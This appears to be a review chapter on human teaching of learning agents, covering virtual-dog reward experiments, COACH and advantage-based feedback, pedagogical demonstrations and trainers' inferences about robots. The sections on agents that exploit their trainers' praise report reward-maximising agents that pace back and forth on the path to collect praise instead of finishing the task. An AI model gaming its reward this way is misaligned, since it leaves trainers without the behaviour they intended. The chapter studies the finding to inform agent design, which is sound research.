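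A trainer who wanted to motivate an agent would have to punish each step away from the goal about as much as they had rewarded the matching step toward it. A trainer who only wanted to inform the agent would have no reason to balance the two. The loops in people's feedback, which let an agent gain reward by going back and forth, are therefore evidence about what kind of learner people have in mind.

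### Training virtual dogs

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) looked for loops in a garden of three by three tiles. A virtual dog had to follow a path from the bottom left corner, up the left side and across the top, to a house in the top right corner. The other four tiles were flowerbeds. Thirty-nine people each watched 24 different dogs make one move each, covering every possible move from every tile. After each move, they set a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (1).

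The researchers added up the feedback for one six-step loop that goes up, up, right, then down through two flowerbeds and left to the start. Four of these moves are correct for the tile where they begin, counting the move out of the flowerbeds as correct, and two are wrong. A trainer who gave 0.5 for each correct move and −0.5 for each wrong one would give a total of 1. The participants gave an average total of 1.20, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39. Most also expected the dog to care about the total, with 92% saying it would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no feedback at all.

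The slider mixed physical rewards with verbal ones, so participants might have meant the treats as incentives and the praise as messages. In a follow-up, Ho and colleagues gave 40 people a scale with only physical feedback, from a shock to a biscuit, and another 40 a scale with only scolding and praise. Thirty-six people in the first group and 35 in the second produced at least one loop that they judged the dog would like.

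In the 2015 analysis, only 17 of the 39 participants behaved as the signal account predicts, rewarding right moves and punishing wrong ones. Another 17 rewarded any step onto the path, even one away from the house, and punished steps into the flowerbeds. Ho and colleagues call this "state training". Twelve people in this second group had mentioned the house when describing the goal beforehand, so most had understood the task.

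State training suits neither learner. A reward-maximising dog can collect praise by pacing along the path. A signal-reading dog that receives equal praise for stepping forward and stepping back cannot tell which is right. The researchers suggest these trainers may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching the rest of the task, or may have assumed the dog could already tell path from flowerbed. Either way, the trainers were responding to the dog's position, which the signal model leaves out.

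Feedback on isolated moves can't show whether trainers would stop giving a loop a positive total as a dog learned. In a second experiment, 37 people each trained one dog for eight game days. The researchers had fixed the dog's behaviour in advance, so that it improved over the first five days, performed perfectly on days six and seven, and walked the six-step loop on day eight. The participants believed they were teaching it, and they praised correct moves less as the days went on. But on the last day, 24 of the 37 still gave the loop a positive total, and the average total was +0.67.

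The trainers also rated the dog's ability after each day, and these ratings correlated 0.93 with its true level. This suggests that trainers can follow what an agent knows, but the test was easy because the dog's level was just the chance that it would choose correctly, and its mistakes were visible on the screen. Ratings of how much the dog had improved since the previous day correlated 0.85 with its actual improvement in the 2015 analysis, but only 0.44 in the researchers' 2019 reanalysis of the same experiment.

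The total reward for walking the loop also shrank with time. In a longer version with 41 people, the dog performed perfectly for seven days in a row before walking the loop. The average total for the loop was +0.19, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Praise for correct steps along the path had fallen but was still above 0.4, so the dog might still have earned a net reward by pacing back and forth. The experiment did not test this.

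### Agents that exploit their trainers' praise

The dogs in these experiments ignored their feedback, so no trainer ever saw a loop cause trouble. In the 2019 paper's Experiment 3a, Ho and colleagues let 180 people train dogs that really learned. Each person trained one dog for ten game days, and each day ended after ten steps or when the dog reached the house. The dog took a random action 20% of the time. Behind it ran one of six algorithms, with 30 people assigned to each:

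| How the agent used feedback | How it learned | What it assumed at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Maximised it | Trial and error (Q-learning) | Untried moves are worth nothing |
| Maximised it | Trial and error (Q-learning) | Untried moves are worth a lot |
| Maximised it | Planning with a map of the garden | Untried moves are worth nothing |
| Maximised it | Planning with a map of the garden | Untried moves are worth a lot |
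| Read it as a signal | Bayes' rule | All 2,592 policies are equally likely |
| Read it as a signal | Bayes' rule | The target is one of 398 policies that suit some pattern of good and bad tiles |

The researchers first used simulated trainers to check that all six algorithms could learn. One trainer rewarded the dog only for entering the house from the path, and punished it for entering the flowerbeds or walking backwards. Every algorithm learned the whole task from this trainer. Another trainer rewarded each correct move, and mainly the signal-reading agents learned from it.

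The human trainers taught all six kinds of dog to stay on the path, but only the signal-reading dogs to go into the house. The other dogs collected praise on the path instead. Trainers gave them no less praise for the intermediate steps than they gave the signal-reading dogs, and gave slightly more to the dogs that planned than to those that learned by trial and error.

The agents that were best at maximising reward were the hardest to train. Trainers had less success with planners than with trial-and-error learners, and less with agents that expected a lot from untried moves than with those that expected nothing. A weaker maximiser may settle for going into the house because it has not discovered that pacing earns more reward. An improvement that helps an agent learn from a programmer's reward function can therefore make it worse at learning from a person.

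Random moves might have hidden what the dogs had learned, so in Experiment 3b another 180 people trained dogs that never explored at random. The result was the same. If anything, reward-maximising dogs received more praise than signal-reading dogs for the steps closest to the house. Experiment 3c replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy called Alex, who had to reach the bathroom without treading mud on a white carpet. The 180 trainers could only scold, praise or do nothing. They too were far more successful at teaching the whole task to signal-reading learners, and again they did not reduce the praise that reward-maximising learners exploited.

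People started with a model of how the agent updates and kept it even when the agent's behaviour contradicted it. Sophie's trainers had been more flexible when they dropped the messages about objects, perhaps because their problem was easier to diagnose. It is easy to notice that a button has no effect and stop using it, but a dog that turns back at the door could be confused, disobedient or greedy, and each would call for a different response.

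### Could the trainers have been trying to motivate?

Loops alone do not prove that people intend their feedback to inform the learner. The bicycle's programmers intended their feedback as reward and created a loop anyway. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that even people who understand reinforcement learning often make this mistake. The trainers in Experiment 3 might have wanted to motivate the dog and failed to notice the loop it was exploiting. The experiments show which learners people can teach by default, which is what a designer most needs to know, but they are weaker evidence about what people intend.

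Explaining to trainers how the agent learns would help to tell these possibilities apart. If they then rewarded only the final step, their earlier feedback would have reflected a false belief about the agent. If they kept praising each correct move, they would seem more likely to be using praise as a message out of habit. Ho and colleagues leave open whether people might reward purely as an incentive in some settings.

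The two purposes can also coexist. Ho and colleagues point out that praise probably signals "right" and scolding "wrong" because praise is pleasant and scolding is not. The players who praised Sophie to encourage her used a single number both to motivate and to inform. In the dog experiments, where trainers had to respond to every move and saw all the wrong ones, rewards and punishments balanced almost exactly. How often trainers praise may therefore depend on whether they can choose not to respond.

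In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue that informing is the sensible default when the learner is a person. In one of their examples, a mentor praises a student's short, clear sentences, and the student keeps writing that way after graduating, although the mentor no longer reads the work. A learner who wanted only the praise would stop once it ended, but this student took it as information about good writing, which remains useful. In psychology experiments that the 2019 paper cites, learners even took praise as bad news when they believed the teacher knew their ability.

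If people carry this habit over from teaching one another, agents should be built to suit it. But the experiments used one small map, virtual learners and at most 100 moves per trainer. They did not show that the owner of a real dog, which gets tired and has its own wishes, would create a loop that the dog learned to exploit.

### Feedback that depends on what the agent usually does

Like TAMER, both of Ho and colleagues' learners assume that feedback depends on the state, the action and the trainer's goal. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether feedback also depends on how the agent has been behaving.

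Participants in one experiment were told that a virtual dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at reaching a yellow tile without crossing green ones. Bad dogs walked straight across the green tiles, alright dogs avoided them by a needlessly long route, and good dogs took the shortest route that avoided them. For two rounds, the dog behaved as described. In the third, every dog took the alright route, so all participants judged the same first step. On a scale from −50 to 50, they gave that step an average of +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good.

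A fixed function of state and action, such as the $H(s,a)$ that TAMER estimates, cannot produce both praise and punishment for the same step. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than what the agent usually does:

$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$$

Suppose three moves are worth 1, 2 and 3. If the agent nearly always picks the worst, the middle move has an advantage of about +1 and deserves praise. Once the agent nearly always picks the best, the middle move's advantage falls to about −1. The best move's advantage is then about zero, so praise for it fades. Trainers did reduce their praise as the preprogrammed dogs improved, which the original signal model did not explain.

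The trainers' feedback matched the advantage only approximately. A dog that had always taken the "alright" route was doing what it usually did, so the advantage of its step was zero. Yet the trainers who saw this dog gave the most negative feedback on average, although the difference from the "good" group was not statistically significant. Perhaps they were losing patience with a fault they had already seen twice.

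Experiment 3a also fits the advantage account poorly. On that account, a dog that paces by habit should eventually stop earning praise for it, because pacing is no improvement on its usual behavior. But praise for the intermediate steps fell by only about 0.01 per day on the scale from −1 to 1, and no faster for the dogs that exploited the praise. It fell by 0.03 to 0.05 per day for the preprogrammed dogs, which were clearly mastering the task. Trainers may reduce praise when they see success, without tracking the agent's habits as closely as the advantage account requires.

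MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm, COACH ("Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans"), that treats feedback as an advantage. In an ordinary actor-critic method, one part of the program (the actor) chooses actions, while another (the critic) estimates how much better or worse each turned out than expected. COACH puts the trainer's feedback $f$ in place of the critic:

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\, f\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(s,a)}{\pi_\theta(s,a)}$$

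The parameters $\theta$ set the probability of each action, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(s,a)$ is the direction of change that makes action $a$ more likely. Positive feedback moves the parameters in that direction, and negative feedback moves them the opposite way. Dividing the update by the action's probability compensates for common actions receiving feedback more often. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the agent converges to a policy that no small change can improve.

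COACH and TAMER respond differently when a trainer's praise fades. Suppose a robot running TAMER has received a lot of praise for staying still, and predicts feedback of 4 for staying and 3 for moving forward. The trainer then gives a single, weaker praise of 1 for staying. With a step size of 0.5, the prediction for staying falls to 2.5, so the robot moves forward. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this kind of unlearning on a real robot running TAMER. In COACH, any praise for staying makes staying more likely.

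They also trained the robot, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds, to perform five behaviours with a ball and a cylinder. With COACH, it learned each one in less than two minutes. With TAMER, it learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that the trainer taught in stages, for example by luring the robot to the cylinder with the ball. The trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used strategies that COACH supports, so the comparison doesn't show how well the method works with ordinary people.

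### Later tests

Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) combined COACH with a neural network in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. Their agent learned tasks in Minecraft from raw pixels and 10 to 15 minutes of human feedback. They made it always take its most probable action, although the theory calls for random sampling, because a trainer can't tell what the agent's policy is from a mixture of random moves.

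A designer rarely knows in advance which kind of feedback a trainer will give, so *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) analyses COACH with three kinds: the immediate reward, a verdict of 1 for right or 0 for wrong, and the advantage. The paper finds that COACH can settle on a poor policy because it ignores the discount factor and so gives distant rewards too much weight. A variant, E-COACH, discounts feedback by $\gamma^t$ at step $t$ and credits it to every choice made so far in the attempt. This update works with immediate reward because the credits for a choice add up to its long-run return. It also works with the advantage because later feedback averages out to zero, leaving only the feedback for the choice itself.

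The proof for right-or-wrong verdicts assumes that an agent following the target policy earns 1 at every step forever, so it doesn't cover the dog's lesson, which ends when the dog enters the house. With $\gamma=0.9$, going in from beside the door earns a single 1, while pacing earns 0 and 1 alternately, for a discounted total of about 4.7. An agent that adds up verdicts can therefore get caught in a loop even if the trainer never makes a mistake.

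The proofs also assume consistent feedback. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) plotted the feedback of 50 people on three games against the agent's behaviour, and most people's scores did not clearly match it. Some people gave very different scores to nearly identical behaviour at different moments in the same attempt. Changes in the agent's policy can explain different scores on different days of training, but they can hardly explain differences within one attempt, so much of this variation is probably noise or drift in people's standards.

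Simulated trainers seldom depend on the agent in this way. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), Metz and colleagues tried rating behaviour by how far it fell short of an expert's, partly because rewards can be too rare to judge a short stretch of behaviour. Such a trainer compares the agent with a fixed standard, so it would not praise a bad dog for taking the alright route and punish a good dog for taking it. Results from this kind of trainer may therefore not carry over to people.

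The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that any guiding signal that depends on the agent's current ability, not only a human trainer's, is closer to an advantage than to a fixed reward. When a human trainer gives such a signal, it can be only as accurate as the trainer's view of that ability. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) observes that researchers have paid more attention to how agents learn from people's feedback than to how people judge whether their feedback improved the agent.

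## How do people choose what to demonstrate and which kind of help to give?

If people use praise to tell an agent something, they may use demonstrations the same way. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, give the example of cooking chicken. A cook who is only making dinner works as efficiently as hygiene allows, but one who is teaching a beginner might make sure the beginner sees them wash their hands thoroughly after touching the raw meat. To decide what to emphasise, the teacher has to predict what the learner will conclude.

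### Predicting the learner's conclusion

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, turned this prediction into a formula. A teacher who wants the learner to believe hypothesis $h$ chooses examples $d$ with probability

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d\mid h)\;\propto\;P_{\text{learner}}(h\mid d)^{\alpha}$$

The right side is the probability that the learner will assign to the truth after seeing the examples, raised to a power $\alpha$. Suppose one set of examples would leave the learner 80% sure of the truth and another 40% sure. If $\alpha$ is 1, the teacher chooses the first set twice as often as the second, and if $\alpha$ is 2, four times as often. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the probability that the teacher chooses the first set approaches 1. If $\alpha$ is 0, the teacher chooses at random among all sets of examples that fit the truth.

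Always choosing the best set depends on the teacher having an exact model of the learner. Shafto and colleagues argue that spreading choices over several good sets is safer when that model may be slightly wrong. They set $\alpha$ to 1 throughout their paper.

*Showing versus Doing* illustrates the formula with the concept "even numbers", which a teacher could convey with 2, 2, 2 or with 2, 18, 202. Suppose the learner considers three concepts equally likely: the number 2, the even numbers up to 1,000, and all whole numbers up to 1,000. It assumes that each example is drawn at random from the concept, with repeats allowed. Both sequences are then equally likely draws from the 500 even numbers. But "the number 2" would always produce 2, 2, 2, so after seeing that sequence the learner gives "even numbers" a probability of only about one in 125 million. The sequence 2, 18, 202 rules out "the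 number 2" and is $2^3=8$ times as likely under "even numbers" as under "whole numbers", so the learner becomes 89% sure that the concept is "even numbers".

In Shafto and colleagues' full model, the learner also knows that the teacher is trying to help, and each reasons about the other's reasoning until their expectations stop changing. They tested the model with a game in which the teacher marks points inside or outside a rectangle to help a learner locate it. If the learner expects points in opposite corners, it will draw the smallest rectangle that contains them, so those corners are the best points to mark.

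Eighteen students each taught 30 rectangles, using two points for each. After adjusting for area, 87% of the inside points were in corners, compared with 50% expected from random placement. Of the outside points, 97% were in the zone nearest the rectangle. The students chose much like the ideal teacher described earlier, who uses two corners and tiles just outside the edges.

### Clear examples before borderline ones

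People teaching a robot about everyday objects did the opposite. In *How Do Humans Teach*, Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011) asked 31 people to teach a humanlike robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Each participant arranged photographs along a ruler, with a building at one end and a toothbrush at the other, and labelled each object graspable or not. They then showed the robot cards and told it the labels, using as few cards as they felt necessary.

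A learner that knows each object's position on the ruler needs only two cards, one on each side of the boundary, but the participants used about eight on average. Twenty began with the object they considered most graspable and six with the least graspable. Nobody began near the boundary. Fourteen started with clear examples of graspable and ungraspable objects and generally worked inwards, and 14 worked along the ruler from one side to the other. The remaining three, all from the group allowed to speak freely, showed only graspable objects and explained to the robot why each one was graspable.

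Most participants said afterwards that they had wanted to start with clear examples. Khan and colleagues show that this makes sense if the learner doesn't know which feature matters. A learner told that a toothbrush is graspable might think this is because it is white, cheap or found in bathrooms. Suppose each object has $d$ features with values between 0 and 1, and is graspable if its first feature is above ½. The teacher shows a graspable object whose first feature is $a$ and an ungraspable one whose first feature is $b$. A rule consists of one feature and a threshold, and the learner picks at random from the rules that fit both objects.

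On the first feature, any threshold between $b$ and $a$ fits. On each irrelevant feature, the two objects differ by chance, by a third on average, and any threshold in that gap fits too. If these irrelevant gaps add up to $c$, the learner's expected error on a new object is

$$R=\frac{(\tfrac12-b)^2+(a-\tfrac12)^2+c}{2(a-b+c)}$$

With ten features, $c$ is 3 on average. If the teacher shows two objects right at the boundary, almost no rule about the first feature survives, so the learner almost certainly uses an irrelevant feature and is wrong half the time. If the teacher shows the two extremes instead, a quarter of the surviving rules use the first feature. Those rules are wrong 25% of the time on average, which lowers the overall error to about 44%. The best pair is at 0.94 and 0.06.

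Irrelevant features soon stop fitting the examples, because they rarely separate the labels of several objects by chance. By the third pair, the expected value of $c$ is only 0.13, and the best objects to show are at about 0.70 and 0.30. The ideal teacher therefore moves toward the boundary, as many participants did. If the learner considers only one feature, $c$ is zero from the start and the teacher should begin at the boundary.

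The rectangle game fits this account, because its learner had only positions on the board to consider, and both coordinates mattered. But the game isn't a clean test of the account, since the students could mark only two points per rectangle and so had no room to start with easy ones. The account doesn't explain why so many of Khan and colleagues' participants worked along the ruler from one side.

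If the explanation is right, people imagine a robot that notices as many things about an object as they do. The researchers had even told participants that the robot would examine the cards in their sorted order, which should have suggested that it knew the relevant feature. The robot didn't react to the lesson, so participants couldn't discover their mistake. A robot programmed to consider a single feature would learn little from a trainer's first few cards.

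### Doing a task and showing it

A demonstration is harder to choose than a card because the trainer also has to perform the task. *Showing versus Doing* derives the choice in three steps. First, a person who is only doing the task follows the rule described earlier for demonstrators, in which better actions are more probable but mistakes can happen. This gives the probability $P_{\text{Doing}}(j\mid R)$ of each trajectory $j$ under each reward function $R$. Second, an observer who assumes that the person is only doing the task uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward function. Third, a person who is showing the task chooses the trajectory that would lead this observer to the truth:

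$$P_{\text{Observing}}(R\mid j)\;\propto\;P_{\text{Doing}}(j\mid R)\,P(R)$$

$$P_{\text{Showing}}(j\mid R)\;\propto\;P_{\text{Observing}}(R\mid j)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose a room is three tiles wide and two high. The trainer starts in the middle of the bottom row, and the goal is in one of the top corners. To reach the left corner, the trainer can go left then up, or up then left. Both routes take two moves, so suppose someone who is only doing the task takes each 40% of the time and makes a mistake the other 20%. Someone heading for the right corner might end up in the left one by mistake. This is more likely from the middle of the top row, where a single wrong move is enough, so suppose it happens 5% of the time by going up first and 1% by going left first.

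An observer who sees the trainer go left first is therefore about 98% sure (0.40/0.41) that the left corner was the goal, compared with 89% (0.40/0.45) after seeing the trainer go up first. With $\alpha=10$, a trainer who is showing the task goes left first about 72% of the time, although both routes end at the goal.

The researchers tested this with 59 people on a larger grid with three possible goals. They paid one group for reaching the goal and told the other that a partner who didn't know where the goal was would watch their moves, and that their bonus would depend on how well the partner then did. For two of the goals, approaching from one direction made the goal clearer to an observer. For example, to reach the upper of two goals on the right, going up first is clearer than going right first, which would also suit the lower goal. People who were told about the partner took the clearer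 approach 1.82 times out of 3 on average, compared with 1.05 for the other group.

For the third goal, the model predicted no difference, but people who were showing swerved more often on the way. The researchers suggest that these people wanted to look as though they were always heading straight for the goal. The model therefore doesn't account for some of what people do to be understood. People who were showing also took the less revealing approach almost 40% of the time.

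### Detours and loops

In the second experiment, fifty-eight people moved across a grid with white tiles, which were always safe, and a yellow tile, which ended the round and earned points. Each of three other colours, orange, purple and cyan, was either safe or lost the player two points, so there were eight possible reward functions. All participants first learned the game. The researchers then told them which colours were safe and asked half to play for points. The other half also earned points, but they knew that another person would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that this person's points would be added to their own.

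People who were only playing took efficient routes. Those who were demonstrating went out of their way to cross several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and walked back and forth where two safe colours met. They returned to tiles they had already visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for those only playing. They also visited a wider variety of colours, with an entropy of 0.50 compared with 0.39.

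A loop that wastes time for someone doing the task can be useful to an observer. If a step onto purple is four times as likely when purple is safe as when it is not, one step makes an undecided observer 80% sure that purple is safe, and three make the observer more than 98% sure. A player who reaches the yellow tile across white tiles gives no such evidence about purple.

The researchers then gave both groups' routes to a standard inverse reinforcement learning program, which assumed that every demonstrator was only doing the task. Overall, the program's estimates were closer to the true reward function when it learned from people who were showing. A designer can therefore benefit from people's efforts to teach without changing the algorithm, at least in a task like this one.

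The two groups won about the same number of points, because stepping on safe tiles didn't reduce their score. The experiment therefore can't show how much reward a trainer would give up to be clearer. The model doesn't capture this trade-off either, because its formula for showing includes only the observer's beliefs. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to a demonstrator who wants both to get something done and to teach, such as a father who wants his daughter's shoes tied and also wants her to learn how to tie them. Such a demonstrator has to predict how each move will affect both the world and the observer's beliefs.

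In another game, most teachers simply played well. In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) paired a teacher, who could see which coloured shapes earned points, with a learner, who had to collect them. Some teachers taught by replaying each level while the learner watched. In the second of two experiments, 1,078 of their 1,430 demonstrations (75%) achieved the highest possible score. These teachers may not have needed detours, because a high-scoring route already collected many good shapes and avoided the bad ones. Still, the result makes it unsafe to assume that every human demonstration contains a deliberate message.

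A demonstration that completes the task can still teach a robot poorly. In simulations for *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026), every demonstration succeeded, but differences in path, timing or angle of contact lowered the success rate of the robots that learned from them by 70 percentage points on average. When people gave the demonstrations, robots taught by untrained novices had a success rate at moving blocks 63 points lower than robots taught by people who had practised giving demonstrations that robots can learn from.

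### Switching between praise, instruction and demonstration

Trainers often have to choose what kind of help to give before deciding on its content. In *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*, Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024) showed 32 people six short videos of a robot arm making a salad. The arm succeeded in two videos and made mistakes in four, such as dropping onion outside the bowl or pouring from an empty cup. For each video, participants could either judge the robot's behaviour as "good" or "bad", or give instructions from a list of seven, such as "move to left" or "close gripper". They also marked the part of the video their feedback referred to.

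Participants tended to respond to successes with a judgement and to mistakes with an instruction. This roughly fits the earlier calculations of information, because an instruction adds a lot to "bad" but little to "good". When the robot had made a mistake, participants also spent longer on their feedback and marked shorter stretches of video, which helps an agent work out which moves the feedback is about.

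The exception was a video in which the robot poured dishwasher pods into the salad. Participants rated this the worst performance, yet they used verdicts more often here than for the other mistakes. One explained that "it is not about movements, more like not knowing a concept", and that a series of instructions couldn't easily teach that. The choice of help therefore depends on the type of mistake as well as its severity. An agent that treats every "bad" as criticism of its movements would misunderstand this trainer, because the pouring was fine.

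Another 30 people responded to the same videos in their own words. They wrote more after mistakes, but many only described what had gone wrong, for example that the robot had missed the bowl, so the robot would still have to work out how to avoid the error. Some also encouraged the robot, with comments such as "you'll get it next time". All the videos were recorded in advance, so participants never saw whether their help worked, and neither group could give a demonstration.

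In *Uncovering Patterns in Humans that Teach Robots through Demonstrations and Feedback* (2024), 58 people taught a simulated robot arm three reaching tasks with a limited budget. As the arm learned, they could switch between demonstrations and evaluative feedback (praise or punishment). They tended to give feedback earlier in the session than demonstrations. Hilpert and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Christofi and colleagues for the same tendency.

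This order may waste some of the budget. Larian and colleagues found that demonstrations narrow down the reward function most when the number of queries is small. An untrained arm also makes few movements worth praising. But trainers may have good reasons to delay demonstrations. Early feedback lets them see what the robot can do by itself, and they may save demonstrations for the problems that remain. The 2024 results are preliminary and don't show whether people planned this order or turned to demonstrations only when their feedback seemed to fail.

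### When words work better

Sumers and colleagues assigned each teacher to give either demonstrations or written messages, so their experiments show how well each kind of help works, but not which kind people prefer. In the first experiment, 208 pairs completed ten levels. The rule for which shapes earned points could be simple, such as "blue is good", or combine features, such as "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes". Learners who received messages identified the value of more shapes, and their advantage grew as the rule became more complex. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to infer a simpler rule than the true one. For example, someone who sees a teacher collect mostly triangles may conclude that all triangles are good.

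In the second experiment, with 284 pairs, some teachers could see which objects earned points but not their colour, shape or fill. They couldn't state the rule, so they had to describe where the good objects were. Their messages became much less effective, while demonstrations worked about as well as before. A trainer should therefore explain a complicated rule in words if the agent recognises the same features. If the trainer and agent see the task differently, a demonstration is safer, because the trainer can perform well without knowing which features the agent recognises.

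### Changing the task or the robot

All these studies limited the trainer to one or two kinds of help. Hilpert and colleagues let people suggest any kind. Thirty-four participants watched videos of the cleaning robot from the first section and of a robot arm learning to push a box of medication across a table to a patient. Each robot appeared in three videos, from early, middle and late in its training. After each video, participants wrote how they would help the robot learn the task better, which produced 204 answers.

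The researchers grouped the answers into four parts of a teaching decision, whose initials give their TOSS framework its name.

| Part | What it describes | Example from an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The behaviour that prompts the trainer to act | "it fails to even touch the box" |
| Objective | What the trainer wants to achieve | "avoid damaging furniture" |
| Signal | How the trainer communicates | "provide a map with dirty area and furniture" |
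| Strategy | The trainer's general approach | "i wouldnt have that many vases" |

Success as well as failure could prompt participants to respond. They distinguished a persistent habit from a single slip, and they judged the robot by what the task required and by how it had behaved earlier. They could therefore approve of a robot that still missed the target but aimed better than before. This resembles the advantage account of praise, although here people described their judgements instead of pressing a key.

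Participants wanted the robot to move in a certain way, complete the task, or know something. Those who wanted it to know something assumed it could use facts, but the cleaning robot had only its table of Q-values.

The signals were praise or punishment, corrections, demonstrations, information and deliberately doing nothing. One participant would have avoided moving anything once the robot had started to learn the best path. Some people chose to do nothing because they wanted the robot to explore, and others because they thought it had mastered the task. One admitted, "I have reached the end of my wisdom". An agent that receives no feedback can't tell these reasons apart.

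Many people also wanted to change something other than the robot's behaviour. Some acted as task designers and suggested removing vases or always starting the medication in the same place. Others acted as engineers and proposed a new sensor, a clip-like hand or a better learning algorithm. In the notation of the first section, these engineers wanted to change $U$, the way the agent learns, while a coach who praises or corrects changes only $k$, what it has learned so far. Hilpert and colleagues suggest that trainers may coach a robot until it seems to reach its limit, then switch to changing the task or the robot. An interface with only two feedback buttons would prevent this switch and might keep recording praise and punishment from someone who had already decided that such feedback was useless.

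People also skipped parts of the process. Some proposed help before anything had gone wrong, and those who changed the room didn't need to send the robot a signal. A simulated trainer that only reacts to errors would leave out both kinds of help.

The framework is exploratory. One researcher did most of the coding, although senior colleagues reviewed the categories and 26 people checked the framework at a workshop. Some categories overlap, since a request for more precise movements may also be an attempt to prevent accidents. Most importantly, the participants didn't teach a robot. Hilpert and colleagues chose this design so that participants wouldn't adapt their answers to a particular system's quirks, but it also meant that participants never had to carry out their suggestions or see them fail. A participant can write "add a sensor" in a few seconds, while a trainer with a real robot would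 have to find one, install it and perhaps start the training again.

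## How well do trainers understand what the agent knows and how it learns?

A trainer who chooses a teaching action is guessing what the agent has learned, how it updates, and which hypotheses it is considering. A wrong guess about any of these can make the action useless or misleading.

### Three ways to misjudge an agent

An agent can learn something before its behaviour changes. Suppose the cleaning robot has a learning rate of 0.1, and on one tile its table gives 0.5 for moving up and 0.1 for moving right. The true value of moving right is 0.9. Each time the robot tries that move, the entry moves a tenth of the way from its current value to 0.9, so it rises to 0.18, then 0.25, then 0.32. It passes 0.5 on the seventh try, and until then the robot still moves up whenever it isn't exploring. A trainer who has watched six tries may conclude that the robot has learned nothing and change the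 task, although one more try would have changed the robot's behaviour.

A trainer who misunderstands how the agent updates can teach it the wrong thing. Suppose a Q-learning robot breaks a vase, then makes three good moves towards the exit before the trainer presses the punishment key. A person would know the punishment was for breaking the vase, but the robot applies it to its last move. This lowers the value of a correct move and leaves the value of breaking the vase unchanged.

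The trainer may also overlook a hypothesis the robot is considering. Suppose a robot has to sort toys by shape, and the trainer puts a ball in the bin for round toys, which is also the nearest bin. The demonstration fits "use the nearest bin" as well as it fits "match the shape". To distinguish the two rules, the trainer should have picked a ball lying closer to another bin. If the robot's features don't include shape, no demonstration can teach it the rule.

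In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) simulated teachers who knew exactly how a learner updated but could be wrong about its initial beliefs or its features. When the learner gave no sign of its current beliefs, these teachers greatly overestimated how well it had learned, so knowing the update rule is not enough to judge a learner's progress.

The researchers also asked 87 people to teach a virtual learner to sort objects by two rules, one based on distance and the other on shape. Some learners began with a strong preference for the nearest bin. When people couldn't see these learners' guesses, they gave fewer examples of the shape rule, which these learners needed most, and the learners learned less than when people could see the guesses.

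### What people infer from watching an agent learn

Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, studied what people infer from an agent's behaviour when they can only watch. They began by interviewing nine people, who thought aloud while watching recordings of a Q-learning agent crossing a frozen lake. The researchers identified four themes in 264 statements: the agent's goals, its knowledge, how it makes decisions and how it learns.

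They then analyzed 816 responses from the 34 people whose suggestions for helping the cleaning robot and the robot arm appeared in the previous section. Each person had answered one question on each theme after each of six videos. The researchers found four kinds of inference within each theme.

| Theme | Kinds of inference |
|---|---|
| Goals | Completing the task; performing it better; learning about the surroundings; no goals |
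| Knowledge | What the task requires; how to carry it out; what the surroundings contain; no knowledge |
| Decision making | Undirected trial and error; past experience; expected outcomes; no decisions |
| Learning mechanisms | Exploration; feedback; reasoning; no learning |

Participants mentioned machine learning or reinforcement learning in only eight cases, although they had read a short introduction to it. Many described something closer to human thought. Some believed the robot remembered where the vases were, and one thought it had divided the room into four quadrants. In the interviews, participants inferred that the agent wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, but its rewards did not include safety.

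A trainer can misunderstand what the agent knows and still predict its behaviour. A trainer who thinks a robot remembers a vase will correctly expect it to avoid the tile the vase stands on. The prediction fails if someone moves the vase, because the robot's table stores only the values of moves and does not record objects. The robot will keep avoiding the old tile and may drive over the new one.

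People judged overall progress quite well. After each video, participants estimated what percentage of the task the robot had learned. Their estimates rose steadily for both robots. They thought the cleaning robot learned faster at first and the arm faster later, which matched the robots' actual learning curves. This agrees with the 0.93 correlation between trainers' ratings and a virtual dog's true ability.

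The rising estimates alone would be weak evidence, since people expect a robot in training to improve from one video to the next. The change in which robot was ahead is harder to explain by that expectation. But the researchers measured actual progress by the rewards each robot collected, so the result shows that people can follow an agent's performance, not that they can detect learning that hasn't yet affected it.

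In *Grounding Insight*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) reanalysed the same responses and found that people often missed such learning. Some mistook exploration for a failure to learn. Others overlooked gradual gains or believed the robot had lost its knowledge when it made another error. A third group thought the robot gave too much weight to one part of the task, such as avoiding furniture. In the researchers' simulation of the cleaning robot, the Q-table was still changing during an attempt in which the robot's behaviour had already settled.

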